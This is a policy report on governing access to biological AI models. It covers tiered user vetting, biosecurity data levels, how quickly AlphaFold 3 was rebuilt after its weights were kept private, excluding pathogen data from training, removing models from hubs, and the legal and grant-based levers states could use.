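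An API can also widen access. A hospital biologist with no programming experience and no graphics processors can't do much with a file of weights, but she can paste a sequence into a web page. Some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data without receiving the weights.

The licence limits how people who receive the full model may share it. At level 1, the licence can be an ordinary open-source one. At level 2, recipients may pass the model on only to other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not pass it on. A licence can't physically stop anyone from copying a file, so Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature instead of a click. Developers could also let approved users work with the weights on a protected server that prevents downloading.

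Each higher tier adds to the checks on users. To establish that someone is an *identifiable, legitimate user*, the developer automatically confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. An institutional email address is often enough. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer looks at its website.

If an applicant also needs *a reason* for access, the developer confirms their identity by phone, video call or government document. The developer then looks for evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an ORCID record (a researcher's permanent online identifier). The applicant should also have completed a training course on misuse, if a suitable one exists.

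At the strictest level, the developer checks documents about a specific project, such as a grant or evidence of institutional oversight, and may contact a colleague of the applicant who knows the plans.

DNA suppliers already make similar but more extensive checks. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for models because a model supplies no physical material. None of these checks can establish what a person intends. A university biologist with bad intentions would probably pass most of them, although she would leave a record under her name. The checks also tend to favour researchers at well-known institutions. One of the experts thought a person, rather than an automated check, should evaluate what applicants say about themselves.

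### An example with a gene-therapy virus

Suppose a university laboratory has trained a model on adeno-associated virus, or AAV, a virus that doctors use to carry working genes into patients' cells. Many people already have antibodies against natural AAV that can block the treatment. The model designs variants of the virus's outer shell that those antibodies don't recognise.

This is NTI's own example of level 3. Evading immunity is useful in a treatment, but someone might also want it in a dangerous virus, and the variants are new. The model would be unlikely to work on other viruses, which keeps the level down. The laboratory should still consider how it got its data, because Carter and Butchello suggest that a model might belong at level 4 if its developers generated new pathogen data on a large scale, or over repeated rounds of measuring and retraining. AAV isn't known to cause disease,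 so level 3 seems right even if the laboratory worked in rounds, but a more cautious group could choose level 4.

At level 3, a doctoral student at another university can query the model once she has registered with her institutional email. A scientist at a gene-therapy company wants the weights so he can fine-tune the model on his company's variants. The laboratory talks to him by video, confirms that the company works on gene therapy, records his reason and has him sign a licence that forbids sharing. An anonymous applicant with a free email account gets neither kind of access. If he belongs to a community laboratory with a public website and can explain his work there, he could qualify to send queries.

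Carter and Butchello describe the work of managing access but give no figures, so the numbers here are assumptions. If 1,000 people a year register for queries and each registration takes staff five minutes, that comes to about 83 hours. If another 100 people request the weights and each request takes an hour, the total is about 183 hours, or between four and five working weeks a year. The laboratory could probably manage this while the student who built the model is still there, but after she leaves, someone else has to do it for as long as people want the model.

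Hosting a model could cost more than training it. Renting one graphics processor for a year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500, while training RoseTTAFold cost about $10,000. A server that starts only when a query arrives would be cheaper but slower. Someone also has to update the software and answer users' questions.

The laboratory also needs a licence and perhaps a data agreement, and it should find out whether export controls apply to users abroad. No standard templates exist. In one of the case studies, a small foundation that shares biological datasets spent considerable time and money on lawyers because a single licence didn't suit all the contributors. It also worried about legal liability.

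Two American national laboratories in the case studies reported no such difficulties. They already had large computers, lawyers and procedures for vetting partners. This supports Rivera's suggestion that national laboratories could host models for universities. However, some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that a platform run by the US government might put off foreign scientists. One added that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves in case their interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. An independent platform could avoid some of this distrust, but it would need funding. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the framework. Developers of level 2 models already have a cheap option, because they can set Hugging Face to require users to register and accept a licence before downloading.

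Funders can pay for a server, but only universities can change their promotion criteria. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a response to the framework, a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees points out that universities reward open release. It took years to persuade these committees to value open-source software, and most still wouldn't count a managed release as a comparable achievement. For this reason, and because of the cost of maintaining a hosted service, the writer doubts that academic laboratories will adopt the framework.

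### Schemes that exist or are being built

Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, run a tiered scheme for the data and code from one study. The study found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that DNA suppliers' screening missed some of them, and the researchers delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted a fix. Under the scheme, described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a researcher tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and if it approves, she signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The tiers range from low-risk summaries to the software itself. The scheme also provides for releasing material once the risk has passed, and for another organisation to take over if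 IBBIS closes.

Few university laboratories could copy the whole scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund it indefinitely, and a specialist committee decides on applications. The scheme is also designed for occasional requests from researchers, while a popular protein model might get thousands of queries a day. But a laboratory could adopt parts of it at little cost, such as setting a date to reconsider the restrictions and naming a successor to look after the files.

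Anyone can use AlphaFold 3's server, but only non-commercial researchers can download its weights. These terms are close to NTI's conditions for a level 2 model, except that NTI would treat chemists at pharmaceutical companies as legitimate users, while Google DeepMind excludes them. The restriction therefore protects a commercial interest as well as limiting misuse. Other groups have since built open alternatives.

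Biohub checks both what people ask for and who they are. Its platform restricts certain keywords and sequences, and a scientist who needs them can fill in a short form. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says approval may take up to 30 days, which may be tolerable for someone planning a year's research but not for someone responding to an outbreak. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids using the service to reconstruct restricted biological agents or to get around its filters, and it allows Biohub to monitor use and suspend accounts. These controls apply only to Biohub's own service, so they don't affect people who run openly released weights on their own computers.

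CEPI, the vaccine funder, is planning a much larger system. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to bring together data and AI tools for every stage of vaccine development, from tracking pathogens to applying for regulatory approval, with AI agents for multi-step tasks. According to Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, users who want higher-risk data or tools will have to pass stricter checks. (Carter, who co-wrote NTI's framework, also advises CEPI.) The same access system will protect patients' data, trade secrets and data covered by international sharing agreements. That should make it more affordable, since CEPI needs contracts and identity checks for those purposes anyway.

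CEPI also plans an automated agent to watch for signs of misuse, and it has engaged RAND to identify ways someone might misuse the platform. Technical development was only beginning when Carter and Olsen wrote, so nobody yet knows how well the tiers will work. Speed may be the hardest requirement, because CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to have access during an emergency. It intends to define clear criteria for this in advance.

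### Letting universities vouch for users

Most of these schemes make the host decide whom to trust. Universities already know their own staff, so they could take over part of that work. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system based on banks' rules for preventing money laundering. Researchers apply through their university, which confirms their identity and planned use and checks their names against government sanctions lists. The host decides which universities can vouch for researchers, and requires more from them for riskier models. A university could also sponsor independent researchers, taking responsibility for what they do.

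The host then compares what users do with what they said they would do. If a vaccine researcher generates sequences that resemble influenza proteins, the software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit her project, and she carries on. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria generated the same sequences, the reviewer would look more closely. Feldman and colleagues want people rather than software to decide whether to suspend a user, because a person can consider the context and is less likely to penalise someone by mistake.

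For its own models, OpenAI already puts much of the responsibility on institutions. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company offers a less restricted version of its services to selected organisations that have contracts with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI says it asks applicants to affirm on the application form that they have, among other things, channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider threats.

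This approach would save the AAV laboratory a lot of work, since it wouldn't have to investigate each applicant. But every applicant's university would need an office willing to vouch for people, and its staff might find it awkward to refuse a successful professor. Feldman and colleagues propose that a university that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool should lose access altogether, and that hosts should share lists of those they have excluded. Universities would certainly take that penalty seriously, but it would also punish hundreds of scientists who had done nothing wrong. Most of the monitoring also depends on users going through an API, and very few biological models are available only that way.

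### Can other scientists still check the work?

Managed access can conflict with the openness that many journals and funders require. Several organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. One American national laboratory restricted access to a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the United States, then found very few journals that would publish the model's results.

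The access a scientist needs depends on what she wants to check. If she doubts the AAV laboratory's reported accuracy, she can submit the test sequences through the API and calculate it herself. If she suspects that some of those sequences were also in the training data, she needs to see that data. Carter and Butchello say developers should treat peer review and reproduction as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible, so at level 3 she could apply for the full model.

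Reviewers are usually anonymous, so the laboratory can't check a reviewer's identity by video without finding out who is judging its paper. It may also be tempted to delay a request from a rival. A journal or an independent platform could make the checks instead and give the reviewer access without telling the laboratory who she is. One participant in the NTI project suggested that journals should set up or support such platforms. *Science* published the screening study with the IBBIS scheme in place, which is some sign that journals will cooperate. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

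Readers may also want to repeat the work years later. If the host has updated the model by then, the same query may produce a different answer, and if the host has switched it off, readers won't be able to run the query. A platform should therefore keep the exact version that the paper describes. Open downloads have the advantage in this respect because many people keep copies.

These measures work fairly well for checking a result, but less well for building on it. Someone who fine-tunes the AAV model makes a new model that still contains much of the old one, which the level 3 licence forbids her to pass on, so she would need the original laboratory's permission to publish her own weights. Under such a licence, every group that published a fine-tuned version of ESM-2 would have had to ask Meta for permission. This requirement would hinder science considerably, which is a good reason to keep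 most models at level 1.

### Restricting the data instead

If the dangerous part of a model comes from its training data, controlling the data may be easier than controlling the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A shorter version appeared in *Science* in February 2026. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

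| Level | Type of data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei) | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
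| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced versions of such traits, for virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

The restrictions would cover only new data. Yassif argues that trying to remove information already on the internet would probably be futile and could damage public health work that relies on it. She adds that most of the data needed for future models doesn't exist yet. The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, puts the share that would face additional restrictions at about 1%.

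The main argument for this approach is that data seems to determine what a biological model can do. ESM3 and Evo 2 both performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data, and later training on such data improved Evo 2's predictions about viruses that infect people. Code and computing power are easy to get, but measuring how thousands of mutations change a virus takes a specialised laboratory. Controls on data could therefore limit a small, cheap model that no compute threshold would cover, and they would apply before anyone had trained or published it. Moritz Hanke, another co-author, told Euronews (2026) that when developers worldwide release open-weight models, limiting access to sensitive pathogen data may be one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk.

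Restricting access to data on dangerous viruses could make open release of a model easier to defend. A developer who leaves these viruses out of the training data worries that someone will add them back by fine-tuning. If the data needed for that is hard to get, the developer is less worried about this and has less reason to withhold the weights.

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in what Bloomfield and colleagues call trusted research environments. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and the operator would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing health records in England, already works this way. Training an AI model would be more difficult, because the secure computer would need far more processing power. The operator would also have to keep the weights of any model trained on high-hazard data on the secure computer,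 so a laboratory that used BDL-3 data could publish its findings but not the model's weights.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules in the United States. The head of a research group would classify an experiment's data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to groups with government grants.

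The deadlines and appeals address a common complaint from scientists. Committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request, and some of their decisions look arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite both problems, which vague categories would make worse. Read literally, BDL-3 could cover the AAV laboratory's measurements of immune evasion, because AAV is in the same family, the parvoviruses, as a human virus that causes a childhood rash. A group trying to improve gene therapy would then have to work in a secure environment designed for pandemic viruses. The proposal calls for more precise definitions, but nobody has written them yet.

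The levels also rest on an uncertain scientific assumption, that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements, citing the phage experiment as an example. If larger models can learn enough from sequences, the strictest controls will protect the wrong data, and most of the useful sequences are already public. Yassif likewise considers it an open question whether restrictions on human pathogen data would be enough.

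The secure environments would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. EBRC (2026) argues that federal managed-access infrastructure makes it safe to open up data, which suggests that some datasets could become more widely available. That benefit could help justify the expense. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on volunteers, is a precedent. Researchers apply to a committee that checks whether they are genuine.

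Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak, so that laboratories could share data at once, since delays could cost lives. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide when an outbreak has become significant. This is least clear in the first few weeks, when sharing may matter most. Data published during the emergency would also stay public after it ended.

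## Can a model be restricted after release, or once others can rebuild it?

Nobody can reliably restrict a biological AI model once its weights are public, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. A restriction that starts before release can last longer, but how much longer depends mainly on whether outsiders can get the data to build their own version. Others could imitate AlphaFold 3 using public data, and a start-up released a comparable model four months after Google DeepMind published the original.

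### How long AlphaFold 3 stayed exclusive

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. They kept the code and weights private and offered a web server with a daily limit on requests. Users could choose small molecules only from a fixed list, which ruled out testing a new drug, and the terms forbade commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists had signed a protest letter by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and told the editors that publishing it without code would be a mistake.

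Safety was at most part of the reason for the secrecy. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, listed biosecurity among the factors the journal weighs in deciding whether authors must share code. But John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed any added biosecurity risk. That gave other scientists little reason to think a copy would be dangerous. Drug companies also had a strong reason to want one, because Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to design drugs for itself and with pharmaceutical partners.

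The paper did include pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a programmer can turn into working software. GEN reported that by June, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had begun rebuilding the model from the pseudocode. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* describes what followed as a global race to build a version that companies could use.

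Chai Discovery, a start-up whose investors include OpenAI, finished first, releasing Chai-1 on 9 September 2024, 124 days after the *Nature* paper. On PoseBusters, a test of how well a model places small molecules against a protein, the company reported a success rate of 77%, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 (Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024)). The company seems to have relaxed its licence terms later. The preprint's abstract, reproduced by PREreview, limits the downloadable weights to non-commercial use, but the announcement now lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

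Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use on 11 November, 187 days after publication and roughly when it had promised to (Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*). Drug companies still couldn't use them, but researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released an alternative, Boltz-1, the same month. Its licence lets anyone use, change and share the weights, training code and data. The Boltz-1 preprint is dated 19 November, 195 days after the *Nature* paper.

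Boltz-1 shows how little a rebuild can require. Two graduate students led the work, which took four months. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, describe starting from the method in AlphaFold 3's supplementary material and training on structures from the public Protein Data Bank, with the same cut-off date that Google DeepMind had used. They added about 270,000 predicted structures that the makers of OpenFold, an earlier copy of AlphaFold2, had already shared. The amount of training is easy to compare:

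examples processed = training steps × examples per step

The MIT team trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps with a batch size of 128, which comes to about 8.7 million samples. AlphaFold 3's training ran for nearly 150,000 steps with a batch size of 256, or about 38 million samples, so Boltz-1 took roughly a quarter of the computing time.

The copy performed about as well as AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 had a slight edge in overall accuracy, which Wohlwend and colleagues attribute to its better handling of DNA and RNA. The differences in predicting how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules were within the confidence intervals. A refined version, Boltz-1x, made more physically realistic predictions than AlphaFold 3. 97% of its top predictions passed checks for faults such as overlapping atoms, compared with about 58% for AlphaFold 3. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency helped fund the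 open version through a programme that looks for medical countermeasures.

Larger organisations took longer. The Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix in January 2025. The OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of academic and industry partners, released a preview of OpenFold3 that October. Its builders included AlQuraishi's group, Seoul National University and the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (OpenFold Consortium).

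| Model | Public release | Time after AlphaFold 3 was published | Licence for the weights | Developer's comparison with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | 9 September 2024 | 124 days | Non-commercial at first, now Apache 2.0 | 77% against 76% on one test |
| Boltz-1 | 19 November 2024 | 195 days | MIT licence, commercial use allowed | About equal on most measures |
| Protenix | January 2025 | About 8 months | Apache 2.0 | Better, for the version of February 2026 |
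| OpenFold3 | October 2025 (preview) | About 17 months | Apache 2.0 | Competitive on most tasks, for the version of March 2026 |

Google DeepMind's exclusivity lasted about four months if a non-commercial substitute counts, and six and a half if companies must be able to download and use the substitute for free. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight general-purpose models trail the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. Others rebuilt AlphaFold 3 at the fast end of that range or faster.

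All the accuracy figures in the table come from developers, who have an interest in favorable results. ByteDance's page, *Protenix*, calls the model's 2026 version the first fully open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 when both have the same training cut-off, model size and amount of computing per prediction. A review of such tools, *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), reports this only as the company's claim.

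AlphaFold 3 still leads on some tasks. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, published in June 2026, reports that AlphaFold 3 had a success rate of 47.9% in a benchmark of antibodies binding to their targets, well ahead of the other models. The OpenFold Consortium acknowledges that its model needs to improve on this task. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, from July, puts Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3 in structural accuracy. The remaining gap matters to a company designing an antibody drug, but it matters less for judging whether keeping the weights private also kept the capability private, because a slightly weaker model would do for most purposes.

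### The weights themselves are still restricted

Google DeepMind has been more successful at controlling its own copy of the AlphaFold 3 weights. The request form lets the company refuse anyone, even at the non-commercial institutions that qualify. Recipients may share the weights only within their organisation, and may not copy the model by training a similar one on its predictions. Each file contains an identifier that links it to a particular request, so the company could tell whose copy had leaked.

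Researchers who publish seem to respect these terms two years later. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a November study of whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different hardware, shares its inputs and outputs but says the weights are available only from Google DeepMind. *Blitz* (2026) describes a way to run both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 faster. Its developers plan to publish the weights for their faster Boltz-2 but won't share their AlphaFold 3 version, so people without access to AlphaFold 3 benefit only from the faster version of Boltz-2, its open rival.

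The terms may have held partly because good alternatives exist, so few people gain much by breaking them. People would have more reason to break the terms of a restricted model that had no substitute. The identifier also wouldn't get a leaked file back. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding similar marks in sensitive datasets so that officials could trace a leak, but they warn that making the marks survive editing is technically difficult.

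### Why some models would be harder to copy

To rebuild a model, a team needs a description of the method, computing power and training data. Teams could get all three for AlphaFold 3. *Nature* had published the method, and the Protein Data Bank holds structures that thousands of biologists solved over 70 years. Because a rebuilt model would also have a large market, several teams started work at about the same time. The restriction could last only if every team failed or withheld its model.

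A model trained on unpublished pathogen data would be harder to rebuild. Suppose a laboratory has measured how thousands of mutations affect a virus and trained a model on the results. It publishes the method and the model's accuracy but keeps the measurements and the weights private. Another group might write equivalent software within weeks but still have no data to train it on. The group would have to repeat the measurements, so its progress would depend much more on laboratory work than on programming. Fewer people would also want such a model, so fewer teams would try to rebuild it.

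This advantage would last only while the data stayed scarce. Other laboratories might publish similar measurements for good reasons, such as tracking an outbreak, and a funder or journal might require the original group to release its own. Larger models might also learn enough from public sequences to make the measurements less important. A well-equipped state programme could collect its own data without anybody's permission. A pathogen model therefore might not stay exclusive for years, although AlphaFold 3 does not show that every restriction fails within months.

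### Leaving dangerous data out

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can still control what the model learns by choosing its training data. The Evo 2 team left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes but kept those of phages. The open version of ESM3 left out certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences.

Both exclusions weakened the models on viruses, as intended. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, Evo 2 was worse at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans (roughly, how well a virus with a given mutation still functions). Later work found that further training can partly reverse the effect.

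Few developers have tried this approach. Epoch AI reports that 35% of the 17 biological models with safeguards, or about six, filter their training data. About eleven use safety techniques after the main training, and only one filters what users ask or receive. Epoch AI also cautions that technical limits may restrict how far anyone can secure a model with open weights.

Data exclusion is harder to undo than a filter on a model's answers. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter, but adding the missing knowledge takes suitable data, computing power and enough expertise to judge the result. That would probably stop a casual user, but it would be much less of an obstacle for a trained specialist, particularly since most known viral sequences are already public.

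A larger weakness is that only one person needs to retrain the model on the excluded kind of data and share the result. For example, a vaccine laboratory might train an open model further on virus data for legitimate research, then publish the new weights with its paper. Everyone who downloads those weights gets back some of what the original developer left out, even if nobody involved meant any harm or knew about the exclusion. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar problem in general-purpose models, where well-meaning users can accidentally weaken safety features during fine-tuning, and standard tests often miss it.

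The exclusion also affects honest users. A vaccine developer wants good predictions about human viruses, but the published Evo 2 predicts these poorly. Without a vetted alternative, she has a reason to retrain the open model herself. A model developer could reduce this incentive by publishing the filtered version and giving approved users API access to one with viral data.

The best argument for data exclusion is that it has little downside and makes the safer version the one most people use. Exclusion alone does not stop people from undoing it, and it would work better alongside the controls on new pathogen data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

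### Gates, removals and copies

A model hub can put conditions on a download or stop hosting a model. Hugging Face's registration option, known as gating, only controls downloads from the model's page on that site. Under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, a registered user may lawfully post the weights somewhere else without a gate. A developer who wants to limit access to registered users therefore also has to choose a licence that forbids sharing the weights.

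Even a strict licence may be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's general-purpose models, which researchers allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the terms prohibited it. They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Replacing Apache 2.0 with a stricter licence later doesn't help much either, because the developer can't take back the permissions it gave to people who already have the model.

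A removal works better the fewer people have the file. As a rough guide, suppose that each person who has downloaded a model has the same small chance of posting it again after the hub takes it down:

chance that a copy reappears = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

If 20 people have the model and each has a 1% chance of re-uploading it, a copy reappears about 18% of the time. With 500 people, the figure is over 99%. The 1% is invented, and people would react to each other and to the news that a model was dangerous. But the calculation gives some reason to think that a hub could still stop an obscure model from spreading if it acted within days of the upload. Removing a popular model would mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Many models in Epoch AI's database probably have few users, so models that can still be contained may be more common than AlphaFold 3's fame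 suggests.

People also copy models for reasons other than evading a removal. One Hugging Face repository, *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package*, contains seven models of the AlphaFold 3 type, including Boltz-2, Chai-1 and OpenFold3. Its maintainer converted them to a common format so that one program can run them all. When ByteDance's official server for the second version of Protenix became unreachable, the maintainer used a copy that other users had kept and confirmed that it matched the original. The repository does not include AlphaFold 3's own weights, and the page says they will not be added.

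This is useful for science because it keeps published models available when a company's server fails. But the converted version would also stay up if the original page were taken down. Chai Discovery's *Chai-1* page also appears on Hugging Face under an unrelated account called Iambackup. A hub that decided to withdraw a model would have to look for such copies and decide what to do about models that other people had built from it. If Hugging Face withdrew ESM-2, for example, the many models fine-tuned from it would still contain much of what it learned.

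Removing OpenFold3 is harder still because NVIDIA also offers it for download on its own site (NVIDIA's *openfold3*). The OpenFold Consortium has also published the training data through Amazon's cloud service, together with the training code. Even if every host deleted the weights, a group with enough processors could use the data and code to train the model again.

NVIDIA confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. It had already helped build Evo 2, so it will both develop biological models and own a major site where people share them. NVIDIA is large enough to afford specialists to review the riskiest uploads, and it could make gating the default for models of pathogens. But it also sells the processors that people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep downloads easy. The White House accord that NVIDIA signed doesn't cover protein models that strangers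 upload. Other sites could also keep hosting any models that NVIDIA removed from Hugging Face.

### Which restrictions buy time?

When a model's method and data are public, keeping its weights private delays others' efforts to rebuild it by months. The delay can be worthwhile if somebody uses it for a specific task, as DNA suppliers did when researchers delayed publishing a study of gaps in their screening. Otherwise, it mostly holds up honest scientists while rival teams catch up.

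Keeping pathogen measurements unpublished probably delays others the longest, provided that the developer also protects the weights trained on them. Publishing either one would lose most of that advantage. Excluding data from training raises the effort and skill required, but the length of the delay is unpredictable because a capable group could start undoing the exclusion on the day of release. Restricting access to a popular model or taking it down helps least once it has been freely available, although quick action might still contain a model that hardly anyone has downloaded.

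Restricting a model that experts believe is dangerous may be useful even if another team will soon publish an equivalent. Other teams might hold back too, and those that went ahead would at least have been warned. The objection that restriction is pointless if others will soon rebuild the model was reasonable for AlphaFold 3, which its own developers considered low-risk. The objection also assumes that those teams can get the data.

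A laboratory can restrict access to a model at first and widen it later, but it can't reverse an open release. Google DeepMind began with a server, later gave academics the weights, and could still release them to everyone. A laboratory that is unsure about a model can offer an API for a few months, or share the weights with a few testers, and publish them once the tests are finished. If it publishes first, a worrying test result will come too late to change who has the model.

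## What could a state require of its universities and open-source developers?

A state could require a good deal of them, because the law against biological weapons does not exempt universities or small teams. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must already stop anyone on their territory from making such weapons. But that ban covers physical things and depends on a person's intentions, so it rarely applies to a scientist who publishes a model in good faith. To influence her decision to publish, a state would have to act through her grant, her university, a licensing system, the courts or the companies that sell DNA.

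To test these options, suppose a laboratory of one professor, one postdoctoral researcher and three doctoral students has trained a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus's ability to infect human cells. Their small university has no biosecurity compliance office, and they want to put the weights on Hugging Face when their paper comes out.

### The ban that covers everyone

The Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes. Article IV extends the ban to private people by requiring each member state to take any measures necessary to "prohibit and prevent" these acts on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. The article has no threshold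 for revenue or computing power, so it applies to a doctoral student as fully as to OpenAI.

The UN Security Council added a second duty in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds all UN members, including the few that never joined the Convention. Every member must pass and enforce laws that forbid any "non-State actor" to make, acquire or use biological weapons, or to help someone else do so.

States carry out these duties mainly through criminal law. The main US statute punishes anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, and it does not cover peaceful research. If the five researchers publish their model to help vaccine developers and a stranger later uses it to plan an attack, the researchers have probably committed no crime, because they made no agent and didn't know about the plan. If one of them sent the weights to a group she knew was preparing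 an attack, she could face prosecution for helping it.

Weights also fit badly into the Convention's categories. A computer file isn't an agent or a toxin, and a model built for vaccine research isn't equipment designed for hostile use. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, based on a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts, concludes that the Convention and similar norms predate current AI and are poorly suited to it.

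A willing government could still base rules on both texts. Article IV requires prevention as well as prohibition, and a state could reasonably decide that prevention includes checking the riskiest models before release. Resolution 1540 requires domestic controls over "related materials". These include technology that could be used to design biological weapons, but only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers that technology. A state could therefore add certain models to its own list. Neither text requires a state to take these steps, and restrictions on publication would run into constitutional limits in some countries.

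### Conditions on research grants

Governments have the most leverage over universities through research funding. In May 2024 the US government issued a policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It covered federally funded work on certain pathogens and toxins if the researchers could reasonably expect particular results, such as a virus that spreads more easily. Researchers had to flag such projects, a committee at their institution reviewed them, and the funding agency had to approve a plan to reduce the risk.

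The policy treated computer models much more lightly. It encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous new agent, but didn't require them to. The five researchers trained software and did no experiments with a virus, so they would probably have had no duty to tell anyone.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and 90 days to do the same for a separate framework on buying synthetic DNA. The order mainly targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is research on an infectious agent or toxin that makes it more harmful or transmissible. Training a model on existing data doesn't obviously meet that definition either. In a *Nature* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight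 AI Bioweapons with AI*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research should reflect the risks of AI.

NSTM-6, the replacement for the DNA framework, is a good example of a grant condition with penalties. It appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. A recipient that breaks the rule can lose its funding immediately, be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and face a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against her whole institution.

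A funder could write a similar condition for models. It could, for example, require a qualified person to assess a model in writing before anyone at a funded institution uploads weights trained on measurements of human viruses. If the condition applied to the whole institution and not just to the funded project, it would also cover a model that a student trained with spare computing time. It would cover David Baker's laboratory, which receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and many other American university groups, but it would not cover companies, privately funded institutes or groups of volunteers.

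Grant conditions are also easy to change. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) gave funding agencies 180 days to impose its conditions on researchers. About a year after its release, the new order required agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A university that has just written one set of procedures may be reluctant to spend much on the next.

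Heavy penalties could also make small institutions overcautious. A large university can hire staff to protect its federal grants, but a small one might find it simpler to tell its only computational biology group not to publish any model weights.

### Review before release

A state could also leave the decision to the developer's institution but require it to hold a review. American universities already have committees that review laboratory work. Under NIH guidelines, an institution that does recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The committee considers what people will grow and how they will contain it, so it normally has no reason to review a project done entirely on a computer.

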